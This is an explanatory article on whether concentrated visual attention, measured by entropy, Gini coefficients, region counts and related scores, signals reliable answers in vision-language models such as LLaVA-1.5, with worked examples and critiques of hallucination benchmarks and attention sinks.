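# Attention entropy and sparsity as signs of reliability in multimodal models

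## How vision-language models attend to images, and how their answers go wrong

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about pictures and guide robots. The models write fluently, but some of what they write is false. For example, a model may mention a bench that isn't in the photo or report four players when there are three. Researchers call a statement that the image contradicts or does not support a hallucination, and they have looked for signals inside the model that could help detect such statements.

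One possible sign of whether an answer is reliable is the model's attention. For every word it writes, the model computes attention weights, which set how much each part of the image contributes to that word. Attention entropy measures how spread out these weights are, and sparsity measures how much of the total weight falls on a few parts of the image. Many researchers have taken concentrated attention as a sign that an answer is based on the image, and scattered attention as a sign that the model is relying on common word associations.

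### From photo to answer

Suppose someone gives a model a photo of a living room with a dog on the sofa and asks, "Is there a dog?" LLaVA-1.5 is a good example to follow. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced this open model, and much of the research on attention still uses it. The software first resizes the photo to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into a 24 by 24 grid of square patches, each 14 pixels on a side, for a total of 576 (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). An image encoder called CLIP turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), and a small two-layer network converts each vector into the format that the language model uses for words. The original LLaVA (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023) used a single matrix for this conversion. Both versions produce a row of image tokens, one for each patch.

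The image tokens then join the question's text tokens (words or pieces of words) in a single sequence, which an ordinary language model processes. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5, with 7 billion parameters, the sequence passes through 32 layers. Each layer contains 32 attention heads, which work in parallel to move information from one position in the sequence to another.

Take one head at the last position, where the answer will appear. The head compares a vector from this position, the query *q*, with a vector from every token so far, the key *k*, and gets a score for each: the product of the two vectors, divided by the square root of their length *d*. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares:

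$$a_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}, \qquad s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each share is an attention weight, and one head's weights over the whole sequence add up to 1. The head multiplies a third vector from each token, its value, by that token's weight, then adds up the results and passes the sum to the current position. A small network in the same layer then processes each position separately, and the next layer repeats the whole process. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Yes" gets the highest. If the answer is longer, the model appends the new token and runs again, so every output token has its own set of weights. Each set includes 32 × 32 × 576 weights on the image, more than half a million, so researchers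 work with summaries of them.

The field uses the term "cross-attention" inconsistently. In a LLaVA-type model, one softmax covers image and text together, so "attention to the image" is the image part of ordinary self-attention. Some papers, including *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026), call this cross-attention. The term properly refers to a different design, used in models such as Flamingo and described in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), in which separate layers let text positions attend only to image tokens.

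In a separate cross-attention layer, the weights on the image always add up to 1. In LLaVA, the weights on the image and the text together add up to 1, so a head may give the whole image 0.05 and the words of the question the rest. The sum over the image tokens, called the attention mass, measures how much a head attends to the image but not where. A head with a mass of 0.05 can still put nearly all of it on one patch. *CASA* (2025) also points out that the image tokens stay the same through the depth of the network in the cross-attention design, while every layer updates them in the LLaVA design. By layer 20 in LLaVA, the token for the patch with the dog's ear has taken in information from other tokens too, so an attention heatmap shows which token positions a head drew on, but not exactly which parts of the picture.

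### Grounded and prior-driven answers

The model can arrive at "Yes" in two ways. A grounded answer depends on what the image shows, so if the dog were removed from the sofa, the model would answer "No". A prior-driven answer follows from the wording of the question or from what is usual (living rooms often have dogs in them, and people seldom ask about a dog for no reason), and it would be much the same without the image.

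Whether an answer is grounded in the image is separate from whether it is right. With the dog on the sofa, "Yes" is right whether or not it is grounded. If the photo instead shows a fox in a meadow and the model takes the fox for a dog, its "Yes" is wrong but grounded, because it would have answered "No" for an empty meadow.

Prior-driven answers can also often be right. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked five early models yes/no questions about whether objects were present in images. The correct answer was "Yes" for half of the questions. The original LLaVA answered "Yes" between 95 and 99% of the time, depending on the question set. It got almost every question about a present object right and almost every question about an absent one wrong, for an accuracy of 51 to 54%. MultiModal-GPT answered "Yes" to every question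 in two of the three sets and scored 50% on both. Liu and colleagues attributed LLaVA's tendency to answer "Yes" to its training data, which lacked questions with such short answers.

Priors also affect captions. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) compared the mistakes of older captioning systems with the predictions of two other models, an image model that predicted objects from the image alone and a language model that predicted the next word from the preceding words alone. One system's caption for a plate of food mentioned broccoli and a fork, but there was no fork. The image model had predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the language model's top prediction was "fork". Systems that hallucinated more tended to make mistakes that matched the language model's predictions. Li and colleagues similarly found that about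 half of the objects hallucinated by four newer models were among the ten most frequent in the dataset.

These patterns make priors a likely cause of wrong answers, but they can't show what caused any particular one, because an object that usually lies on a dining table may also resemble something in the image. Testing whether a prior produced a particular answer requires changing the image. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, for instance, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) replace the photo with a blank grey one and check whether the model still predicts the same wrong word.

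### How researchers label hallucinations

Most studies of attention don't test for grounding in this way. They label answers as right or wrong, usually with one of two tools.

CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, works on captions. It relies on MSCOCO, a collection of photos of everyday scenes in which annotators have marked objects of 80 kinds. A program splits the caption into words, puts them in the singular, maps synonyms onto the 80 names ("player" becomes "person") and looks each object up in a list for that photo. The list combines the marked objects with those that people mentioned in their own captions, because either source alone leaves things out and makes models look worse than they are. A special rule keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. Two rates come out of this:

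$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

If a caption describes a woman talking on a phone on a bench, but the image has no bench, CHAIR counts one of the three objects as hallucinated (0.33) and the whole caption as a failure. Attention studies mostly use the labels for individual words. In *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) had two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 describe 1,000 photos, used CHAIR to sort the object words into real and hallucinated ones, and compared the models' attention for the two groups.

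CHAIR's matching is crude. Chen and colleagues found that it counts the colour orange as a fruit, and that it would count a remark about an empty park being a nice place for people as hallucinated people. It also misses wrong numbers, such as a caption that mentions two people when the photo shows one. Scores also depend on the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", the captions grew longer and the share of hallucinated objects rose from 10.5% to 18.8%.

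Partly for that reason, Li and colleagues built POPE, which asks questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" It covers 500 MSCOCO photos with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. Its three versions differ in how they choose the absent objects. The random version picks them by chance, the popular version uses the most common objects in the dataset, and the adversarial version uses those that most often appear with the objects in the photo, such as a fork for a table with plates. The adversarial questions are the most useful for studying priors, because a guess based on which objects usually appear together would be wrong. They are also harder: the accuracy of InstructBLIP, the best of the five early models, fell from 88.7% on the random version to 81.4% on the popular version and 74.4% on the adversarial version.

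POPE's labels also contain mistakes. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all 500 photos. Of the questions labeled "Yes", 9.3% were mislabeled and 13.8% were ambiguous; of those labeled "No", 1.7% were mislabeled and 4.3% were ambiguous. The original annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle and overlooked people behind glass. With the corrected labels, the model ranked first overall dropped to tenth of 17.

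### AUROC

Given such labels, researchers can measure how well a score, such as the concentration of attention, separates right answers from wrong ones. They usually use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible right-wrong pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. Ranking every right answer above every wrong one would give an AUROC of 1, and guessing would give 0.5 on average.

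Unlike plain accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on the mix of cases. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE and a second test set with three questions about absent objects for every one about a present object. A model that always answers "No" would be 75% accurate on the second set and 50% accurate on POPE, while a score that is the same for every answer gets an AUROC of 0.5 on both. But a detector with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms if hallucinations are rare. Hallucinations made up 15 to 26% of the objects in the captions that Chen and colleagues examined, depending on the model.

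Bad labels can distort AUROC substantially. *SpecLook* (2026), a paper on faster vision-language agents, reports that regrading the same answers against corrected POPE labels and dropping the ambiguous questions raised a reliability score's AUROC from 0.805 to 0.896.

The bigger problem for studying attention is that CHAIR and POPE label whether an answer is correct, not whether it is grounded in the image. A model that answers "Yes" to every POPE question is driven only by its prior, yet half its answers are right. A perfect measure of grounding would give all these answers the same low score, so its AUROC for predicting correctness would be 0.5. A poor AUROC therefore doesn't prove that a measure fails to detect grounding, and a good one may come from something other than grounding.

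### The hypothesis

Mann and colleagues use the term "Attention-Confidence Assumption" for the idea that concentrated visual attention marks a trustworthy answer, and they test it across three model families. The reasoning is that when a model writes "dog", its attention weights can concentrate on the dog if the photo contains one, but otherwise spread over the sofa, the curtains and the floor. Song and colleagues similarly argue that more dispersed attention often means a higher risk of hallucination.

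It would also be cheap. The weights already exist once the model has written its answer, so reading them takes a single pass and no extra model. The alternatives are to have a second model check the answer, or to ask the same question ten times and see whether the answers agree, at ten times the cost. (Song and colleagues give up part of this advantage, since their own measure needs a separate model to divide the image into objects.)

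Even before any experiment, there are reasons to doubt that concentrated attention signals a reliable answer. If a question is about a dog, a head that puts all its weight on the curtain is just as concentrated as one that puts all its weight on the dog. Some questions also have no single place to attend to. In an example from Mann and colleagues, the question is whether it is a rainy day, which a model can often tell from the whole scene.

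Support for the hypothesis often rests on a much weaker claim, that attention plays a causal part in the answer. Few would dispute this claim for a LLaVA-type model, because information from the image tokens can reach the position of the answer only through attention. But people often make two stronger claims along with it.

The statistical claim is that concentrated attention predicts correct answers. This could be true even if the attention pattern did not help produce those answers. For example, a photo with one large dog in the middle might lead to both concentrated weights and a correct "Yes" because the photo is easy. Researchers can check this claim using labels and AUROC, as long as they also control for such common causes.

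The other claim is that attention explains the answer, meaning that the model wrote what it did because of the patches with the largest weights. This could be true even if the statistical claim is false, since a model might rely on the right patches around a dog's neck and still get it wrong whether the dog wears a collar. Even a strong correlation between attention and correctness can't establish that attention explains the answer. To test that, researchers have to intervene by covering the patches or changing the weights, and see whether the answer changes.

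## Measures of how concentrated attention is

To test whether concentrated attention goes with reliable answers, researchers first have to measure how concentrated the attention is. They use at least eight measures, which can rank the same two answers in opposite orders. To compare the measures, suppose an image has only four tokens, in a two-by-two grid. One attention head gives the top two tokens weights of 0.30 and 0.05 and the bottom two 0.03 and 0.02. The remaining 0.60 of its attention goes to the text.

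### Attention mass and attention entropy

Added up over the image tokens, the weights give this head an attention mass of 0.40:

$$M = \sum_i a_i$$

To describe how the attention is distributed within the image, most researchers first divide each weight by the mass, so that the image weights add up to 1. This step is called renormalising, and it turns the four weights into shares of 0.75, 0.125, 0.075 and 0.05. Attention entropy is the Shannon entropy of these shares:

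$$p_i = \frac{a_i}{M}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and the example has an entropy of 0.82 nats. Entropy is 0 if one token has all the image attention, and log *N* if *N* tokens share it evenly. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives a number that is easier to interpret. In the example, *e* to the 0.82 is about 2.3, so this head's attention is as spread out as an even split over 2.3 patches.

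Many papers also divide the entropy by its maximum, log *N*, so that it lies between 0 and 1. *LoopVL* (Qian, Gong and colleagues, 2026) does this for a small vision-language model that runs the same layers several times. In the example, the maximum is log 4, or 1.39 nats, and the normalised entropy is 0.59.

Entropy doesn't depend on which patch gets which share. Dividing it by log *N* doesn't make different grids comparable either. Suppose we cut each of the four patches into 144 smaller ones and divide its weight evenly among them, giving 576 patches, as in LLaVA-1.5. The attention falls on the same parts of the picture as before, but the normalised entropy rises from 0.59 to 0.91. This affects comparisons between models that use different numbers of image tokens. It also affects comparisons between photos of different sizes in a model such as Qwen2-VL, which uses more tokens for larger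 images.

### What happens without renormalising

Dividing all four weights by four reduces the mass to 0.10 but doesn't change the shares or the entropy, which stays at 0.82.

This can easily happen in a real model. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) notes that changing a single token's score changes that token's share of the attention but not the ratios among the others. Suppose the text's 0.60 is all on the first token of the sequence. If that token's score rises by 1.8, its weight becomes 0.90 and every image weight falls to a quarter of what it was.

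If we put the original weights into the entropy formula without renormalising, the result falls from 0.69 to 0.31 when we divide the weights by four. To see why, replace each weight by the mass times its share:

$$H_{\text{raw}} = -\sum_i M p_i \log (M p_i) = -M \log M \sum_i p_i - M \sum_i p_i \log p_i = M\,H(p) - M \log M$$

The raw entropy therefore mixes the spread of attention with its total. If *H(p)* is above 1 nat, which is common with hundreds of patches, the raw entropy keeps rising as the mass grows from 0 to 1. A head that puts little attention on the image can then seem more focused than one that attends closely to an object. For example, a head that spreads a mass of 0.60 evenly over ten patches of a dog has a raw entropy of 1.69 nats, while one that spreads a mass of 0.10 evenly over all 576 patches has only 0.87. Renormalising corrects the order, giving 2.30 nats for the first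 head and 6.36 for the second.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, use raw entropy. They average the weights over the heads in a layer and put the averages into the entropy formula without renormalising them. Hallucinated words had higher entropy than correct ones. Differences in mass probably didn't cause this, since hallucinated words also tended to have lower mass, which would usually lower raw entropy. Even so, their values can't be compared with those from papers that renormalise.

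### The Gini coefficient and the top patches

The Gini coefficient is best known as a measure of income inequality. To apply it to attention, sort the *N* weights from smallest to largest and number them from 1 to *N*:

$$G = \frac{2\sum_i i\,a_i}{N \sum_i a_i} - \frac{N+1}{N}$$

The Gini coefficient in the example is 0.54. It is 0 when attention is split evenly and 1 − 1/*N* when all of it is on one of *N* tokens, which is 0.75 for four tokens and 0.998 for 576. More concentrated attention therefore has a higher Gini coefficient but lower entropy. Dividing all the weights by four doesn't change the coefficient, because the mass cancels out of the fraction.

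*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) listed six properties that a measure of sparsity should have, and found that only the Gini coefficient had all six. One is that copying the whole list of weights should leave the value unchanged, so the Gini coefficient of the example stays at 0.54 on the grid of 576 patches, where the normalised entropy rose to 0.91. The paper calls this property arguable for some uses.

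Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, give another reason for choosing Gini over entropy: Gini always lies between 0 and 1. This is a weak reason, because entropy divided by log *N* does too.

Gini values are often near the top of the scale. *MAGIC* (Acharya, Oli and colleagues, 2026) compares hallucinated and other answers in two medical vision-language models. For each model, it lists the five heads whose attention to the image differed most clearly between the two groups. These heads had average Gini coefficients of 0.78 to 0.96, and the two groups differed by only 0.01 to 0.03. In one of the models, two of the five heads had more concentrated attention for the hallucinated answers. A value of 0.9 therefore doesn't indicate unusual focus, and it's only useful when compared with the same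 head's values for other answers.

The share of the top *k* patches is simpler:

$$T_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{(i)}$$

This measure ranks the patches by their share of the image attention and adds up the largest shares. In the example, the top patch has 0.75 of the image attention, and the top two together have 0.875. The top-two total would be the same whether the rest was spread over two other patches or hundreds. Qian and colleagues instead count how many of the top patches it takes to reach 80% of the image attention, as a fraction of all patches. In the example, it takes two out of four, or 0.5. Both measures require choosing a cutoff.

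### Where the patches lie

None of these measures changes if we shuffle the patches. But the parts of an object are usually connected, so attention to two neighbouring patches may mean something different from attention to two opposite corners of the image.

Mann and colleagues therefore count regions. They keep the most attended patches that together hold 30% of the image attention, join patches that share an edge, and subtract one from the number of resulting regions, so that a single region scores 0. In the example, the first patch alone reaches 30%, so the score is 0. The count doesn't depend on how large the regions are or what they contain. It also penalises a model for attending to two dogs at opposite ends of a photo, even if the question is how many dogs there are.

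Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, use a related measure, which they call spatial entropy. They keep every patch with an above-average weight and join patches that touch, including at the corners. They then compute the entropy of the region sizes, where |*C*ᵢ| is the number of patches in region *i*:

$$H_{\text{regions}} = -\sum_i \frac{|C_i|}{\sum_j |C_j|} \log \frac{|C_i|}{\sum_j |C_j|}$$

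The term "spatial entropy" can mean the entropy of region sizes, but Mann and colleagues and Qian and colleagues both use it for the ordinary entropy over patches. The two measures can give very different values. If a head spreads its attention evenly over the left half of LLaVA-1.5's grid, the attended patches form a single region, so the entropy of region sizes is 0, but the ordinary entropy is 5.66 nats, close to the maximum of 6.36.

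Laplacian energy measures how rough the attention map is. Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *When Looking Is Not Enough*, apply the Laplace operator to each head's map. In its most common version, this means adding up the weights of a patch's four side neighbours and subtracting four times the patch's own weight. Neighbours outside the image count as zero. The energy is the square root of the sum of the squared results, averaged over heads:

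$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{h=1}^{n} \left\| K * A_h \right\|_F$$

Here *n* is the number of heads, *A*ₕ is one head's map of weights and *K* is the operator. For the four patches in the example, the results are −1.12, 0.12, 0.20 and 0, and the energy is 1.14.

Unlike entropy, the energy depends on how the patches are arranged. Two patches with weights of 0.5 each, in the middle of a large grid, have an energy of 3.16 if they're far apart and 2.45 if they're side by side. Cao and colleagues don't renormalise the weights, so the energy is also proportional to the mass, and dividing both weights by four divides the energy by four. They use the energy to find the layers at which a wrong answer forms. A layer can stand out either because its attention map is rougher or because it attends more to the image overall.

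### Entropy over objects

Suppose a head splits its image attention evenly between two patches, one on a dog's head and one on its back. The entropy over patches is log 2, or 0.69 nats, even though the head attends to a single object. If the dog is larger in the image, the entropy can be higher still. Song and colleagues argue that patch entropy conflates the model's uncertainty about the content with the size or number of objects.

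Their segment-level entropy is meant to separate these. After renormalising one head's weights, they run a segmentation model, Mask2Former, which divides the image into classes such as "dog" and "sofa". Each image token gets the class that covers most of its patch. They then add up the shares within each class and compute the entropy over the classes, divided by its maximum:

$$p(c) = \sum_{i \in c} p_i, \qquad S = -\frac{1}{\log |C|} \sum_{c} p(c) \log p(c)$$

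Here |*C*| is the number of classes. The two patches on the dog now have an entropy of 0, as long as the picture contains at least one other class; with only one, the formula would divide by zero. In the four-patch example, if the top two patches show a dog, the third a sofa and the fourth a curtain, the dog has a share of 0.875. The segment-level entropy is 0.42, compared with 0.59 for the normalised patch entropy.

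Correcting for the size of objects can make evenly spread attention look concentrated. In a photo that is 85% grass, with three small objects that cover 5% each, a head that spreads its attention evenly over every patch has a segment-level entropy of 0.42, because most of its attention falls on grass. The measure also depends on the quality of the segmentation, and it treats two dogs as one class, which is a drawback if the question is about only one of them.

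Segment-level entropy can be low even when very little attention goes to the image. To detect hallucinations, Song and colleagues therefore use the score *M*(1 − *S*), where *M* is the attention mass and *S* is the entropy. The example scores 0.23, and dividing all the weights by four reduces this to 0.06.

### Averaging over heads and words

Researchers also have to combine the maps of many heads and words into one number, and the result depends on whether they average before or after measuring concentration. Suppose two heads put the same total attention on the image, one all on a patch of the dog and the other all on a patch of the curtain. Each map has an entropy of 0, so the mean entropy is 0. But if we average the two maps first, each patch gets half the attention and the entropy is log 2.

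Averaging the maps first can never give a lower result than averaging the entropies, provided each head's weights are renormalised first. The gap is equal to a measure that Li and colleagues, in their work on visual blur, use for the disagreement between heads. It's the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each head's shares *p*ₕ from the mean of all *n* heads, written *p̄*:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_h \sum_i p_{h,i} \log \frac{p_{h,i}}{\bar p_i} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_h H(p_h)$$

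For the two heads on the dog and the curtain, *D* is log 2 − 0. The entropy of an averaged map can therefore be high either because the individual heads are scattered or because each focuses on something different. Heads may disagree harmlessly, with one attending to a dog's face and another to its collar, and *D* is 0 even when every head attends to the same irrelevant patch.

Mann and colleagues average the original weights and renormalise afterwards, so heads with more mass have more influence. If the head on the dog had a mass of 0.40 and the one on the curtain 0.01, the entropy of the averaged map would be 0.11 rather than 0.69.

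Mann and colleagues also average over all the tokens in an answer, which causes the same problem. If the answer is "a dog and a cat", attention may be concentrated on the dog for one word and on the cat for another, but the average is spread over both.

Acharya and colleagues instead combine the weights for all the words of an answer into one list and compute a single Gini coefficient for each head. This makes the coefficient depend on differences in mass between words, which it doesn't when computed for each word separately. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over the same four patches for each of two words, with a mass of 0.40 for the first word and 0.10 for the second. Each word has a Gini coefficient of 0, but the combined list has one of 0.30.

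| Source | Measure | Weights renormalised over the image? | How the maps are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (visual blur) | Patch entropy | No | Average heads in a layer, then compute |
| Mann and colleagues | Patch entropy, regions | Yes, after averaging | Average heads and answer tokens in a layer, then compute |
| Qian and colleagues | Patch entropy | Yes | Compute for each head and token, then average |
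| Qian and colleagues | Gini | Yes, after averaging tokens | Average tokens for each head, compute, then average heads |
| Acharya and colleagues | Gini | No | Put all answer tokens in one list, keep heads separate |
| Song and colleagues | Segment-level entropy | Yes | Compute for each head, then average the combined score over middle layers and heads |
| Cao and colleagues | Laplacian energy | No | Compute for each head, then average heads in a layer |

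Two papers that report "attention entropy" may be measuring different things. Even within *LoopVL*, the entropy curve covers only the words of the answer, while the Gini curve also includes those of the instruction.

### Attention sinks

A head can also concentrate its attention on a token that contributes almost nothing to the answer. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes an attention sink as a token that draws a lot of attention but contributes little. In language models, this is often the first token of the sequence. A common explanation is that a head's weights must add up to 1, so even when no token is useful to the head, the weight has to go somewhere. Putting it on a token with a very small value vector is harmless because this adds very little to the head's output.

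Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found sinks among the image tokens as well. LLaVA-1.5 gave high weights to the same unrelated patches when it processed the words "knife" and "cup". Such patches lie mostly in the background, and their vectors have extreme values at the same few fixed positions as the vector of the first text token. The researchers used these values to identify the sinks and then blocked the text tokens from receiving anything from them. Performance barely changed, but it dropped significantly when they blocked the same number of random image tokens.

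Sinks make attention look concentrated. Suppose the patch with a weight of 0.30 in the example is a sink. Removing it raises the normalised entropy from 0.59 to 0.94 and lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.54 to 0.20, because the head's attention to the rest of the image, with weights of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, is close to even.

Attention sinks can greatly lower entropy in real models. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied ten models on questions about small objects in large photos. They counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times an even share of the attention and lay outside the object. At the layer where sinks were strongest, they received between 24 and 81% of the attention within the image in seven models, and at most 12% in the other three. Qwen3-VL-8B had about four sinks per image, which together received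 66% of the image attention. On a grid of 576 patches, a head with this much attention on four sinks would have a normalised entropy of only 0.58, even if it spread the rest evenly.

The language model seems to strongly influence whether sinks appear. Sinks held 2% of the image attention in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, which uses the same image encoder but a different language model. A difference in entropy between two models may therefore come from their sinks rather than from how well they locate objects.

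Zhang and colleagues also found that these tokens draw attention because their keys point in nearly the same direction as the main text sink's key, so a query that scores the text sink highly also scores them highly. When the researchers copied the text sink's key to eight random image tokens, those tokens received 91 to 97% of the image attention. Random keys of the same length attracted at most 9%.

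They then removed this direction from the sinks' keys. In four of the models, most of the freed attention went back to the text sink, and accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points. Before the edit, the most attended patch was never on the object in question, but afterwards it was on the object in 16 to 72% of images, depending on the model. So in these models, a measure of concentration could change sharply while the answers stayed nearly the same.

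In the other three models with strong sinks, all from the Gemma-4 family, the sinks do matter. They have value vectors of ordinary size, and editing their keys changed the models' output. It would therefore be a mistake to discard every highly attended background token without checking what it contributes.

Another complication is that image encoders have their own sinks. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) found that these carry broad information about the picture and that the language model associates them with the main object, such as a cat or a person. The evidence for this association comes from inspecting examples. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the language model largely ignores the encoder's sinks and has a different set. The tokens in that set are nearly identical across images, even before the first layer, so they can hardly contain much information about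 a particular image.

Attention sinks might reverse the expected link between concentration and reliability. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, looked for highly attended image tokens whose vectors keep giving the same meaningless result when translated into words at each layer. In LLaVA-1.5, for example, two background tokens kept producing "kwiet" while the model was writing "phone". In the 300 heads that attended most to the image, such tokens received a larger share of the image attention when the model wrote hallucinated words than when it wrote correct ones. More attention on a few of these tokens would usually lower the entropy, so lower entropy could go with more hallucination here.

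### The heads that locate objects

Some heads attend to the right part of the image. Kang and colleagues gave ten vision-language models photos, each paired with a short phrase describing one object. For each photo, they first discarded the heads with low attention mass (below 0.24 in the smaller LLaVA-1.5). From the rest, they picked the ten heads with the lowest spatial entropy, which they define as entropy over region sizes. They repeated this for 1,000 pairs of photos and phrases and counted how often each head was picked.

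The three heads that came up most often were enough to locate objects well. The researchers added up their attention maps, drew a box around the most attended area, and counted the box as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with the true one. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5, the boxes were correct for 86.5% of phrases in RefCOCO, a standard test set, compared with 87.0% for Shikra-7B, a model trained specifically to give the positions of objects.

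This is good evidence that attention can contain accurate information about location, but it doesn't show that low entropy identifies that information. With the larger LLaVA-1.5, the method scored 87.2%. Selecting heads by spatial entropy alone reduced the score to 31.3%, and selecting them by attention mass alone reduced it to 23.9%. Using both criteria but choosing new heads for every photo gave 67.4%. A head's attention can cluster tightly on the wrong part of a photo, and it took many photos to find the heads that reliably follow the text.

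Attention heads that locate objects can be focused even when the model fails. When asked for the "third from right" in a row of bananas, the larger LLaVA-1.5 model chose the wrong one, and the attention map of one of its locating heads covered both the third and the fourth. Segment-level entropy would count these two bananas as a single class.

The study also shows that averaging over all heads can hide the few that locate the object. Suppose the three best of the 1,024 heads in the smaller LLaVA-1.5 each put an attention mass of 0.40 on the object, while the others each spread a mass of 0.10 evenly over the image. The three heads then supply only about 1% of the image attention in the overall average, and the entropy of that average is close to the maximum. Kang and colleagues found the average map uninformative for locating objects. Even using five heads instead of three lowered the average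 score for outlining objects across the ten models from 67.1 to 58.9.

Averaging within a single layer loses less information, especially in a layer such as the 14th of the smaller LLaVA-1.5, which contains the model's two best locating heads. With the same assumed masses, those two heads would supply about a fifth of that layer's image attention. The other 30 heads would supply the rest, so the entropy of the layer's average map would mainly reflect heads that don't locate the object.

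## How attention differs between correct and hallucinated words

The simplest way to test the hypothesis is to have a model describe many photos, then sort the objects it mentions into real and hallucinated ones and compare its attention at the two kinds of words. In most studies of this kind, attention is more spread out for hallucinated words. But the differences are often small, and the results are mixed on whether models attend less to the image when they hallucinate.

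### Entropy at object words

In their work on visual blur, Li and colleagues mainly used the smaller LLaVA-1.5 on a random sample of MSCOCO photos and labelled the object words as correct or hallucinated with CHAIR. Attention entropy was higher for the hallucinated words. In one example, the model's attention was concentrated on the computer when it wrote "computer" but spread across the whole picture when it wrote "potted plant", which wasn't in the photo.

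The distribution of entropies also had one peak for real words, but two peaks and a long tail for hallucinated words. This suggests at least two kinds of hallucinated words. If so, their average entropy doesn't describe any one kind well. The difference in means was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but a p-value doesn't measure how large a difference is. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) also found more scattered attention for hallucinated words in several models, with a clear separation in layers 10 to 25.

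Li and colleagues then grouped words by the average divergence in attention between heads and computed the model's uncertainty about the next word in each group. Where divergence was higher, the model was less certain and hallucinated more often. Uncertainty rose with divergence for correct words too, so divergence may partly be a sign of difficult words in general. For example, a small or half-hidden object could increase both divergence and uncertainty.

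They also offer a theoretical argument that disagreement between heads is harmful. It uses a bound on how flexible a simplified one-layer model is, since a more flexible model can fit its training data without doing well on new data. The bound is proportional to

$$\sqrt{H\bar a^2 + \sum_{h=1}^{H} (a_h - \bar a)^2} = \sqrt{\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_h^2}$$

where *H* is the number of heads, *a*ₕ is a limit on the size of head *h*'s weight matrices and *ā* is the average of these limits. For a given average, the bound is lowest when all the limits are equal. But the limits don't depend on the photo, and two heads with equal limits can attend to opposite corners of it. A second theorem gives a tighter bound when each head's output carries more information about the correct word. This doesn't require agreement either, since heads can get that information from different parts of an object.

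*Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared attention entropy for correct and hallucinated words, layer by layer, in two other models, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, using 500 MSCOCO photos. In MiniGPT-4, average entropy was lower for correct words in every layer. In Shikra, it was higher for correct words in some layers. The differences were so small that the researchers multiplied them by 1,000 to plot them. For individual heads, the two groups differed only beyond the fifth decimal place.

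Yang and colleagues applied a softmax to the attention matrices before computing the entropy, which may explain why the differences are so small. If the matrices already contained softmax weights, a second softmax would make almost any pattern look even. In the four-patch example from the previous section, it would raise the normalised entropy from 0.59 to 0.995. On LLaVA-1.5's grid of 576 patches, a head whose entire attention mass of 0.10 fell on a single patch would have an entropy only about 0.00001 nats below the maximum. Attention could then differ a lot between real and hallucinated words with almost no effect on the entropy.

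A second softmax would also tie entropy to attention mass, because larger weights lose less of their contrast. For each image token, Yang and colleagues took the highest weight that any head in a layer gave it, then computed the entropy and the sum of these maximum weights. In MiniGPT-4, the two had a rank correlation of −0.85. If the researchers used the same softmax here, some of this correlation would come from the way they calculated entropy.

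The entropy of the maximum weights was significantly higher for hallucinated words than for correct ones (p < 0.001). But the researchers described the two groups as independent and compared them with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is for paired samples. Unless they matched the words in some way, such as by photo, the p-value is hard to interpret.

MiniGPT-4 is also a poor model for studying where attention falls. A small network compresses the image into a short list of tokens before the language model receives it, so a token doesn't correspond to a single image patch. A head that puts all its image attention on one token may still be using information from the whole image.

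### Attention to the image over the course of an answer

Li and colleagues also tracked attention mass, averaged over layers, through long descriptions. In every model they tested, it fell as the text grew. Hallucinated words mostly came late in the description and had low mass. The 30% of words with the lowest mass included a markedly higher share of hallucinations than the rest.

This difference is the main observational evidence that models shift from relying on the image to relying on their priors during an answer. On this account, a model first describes what is in the photo, then increasingly continues from its own text as its attention to the image fades.

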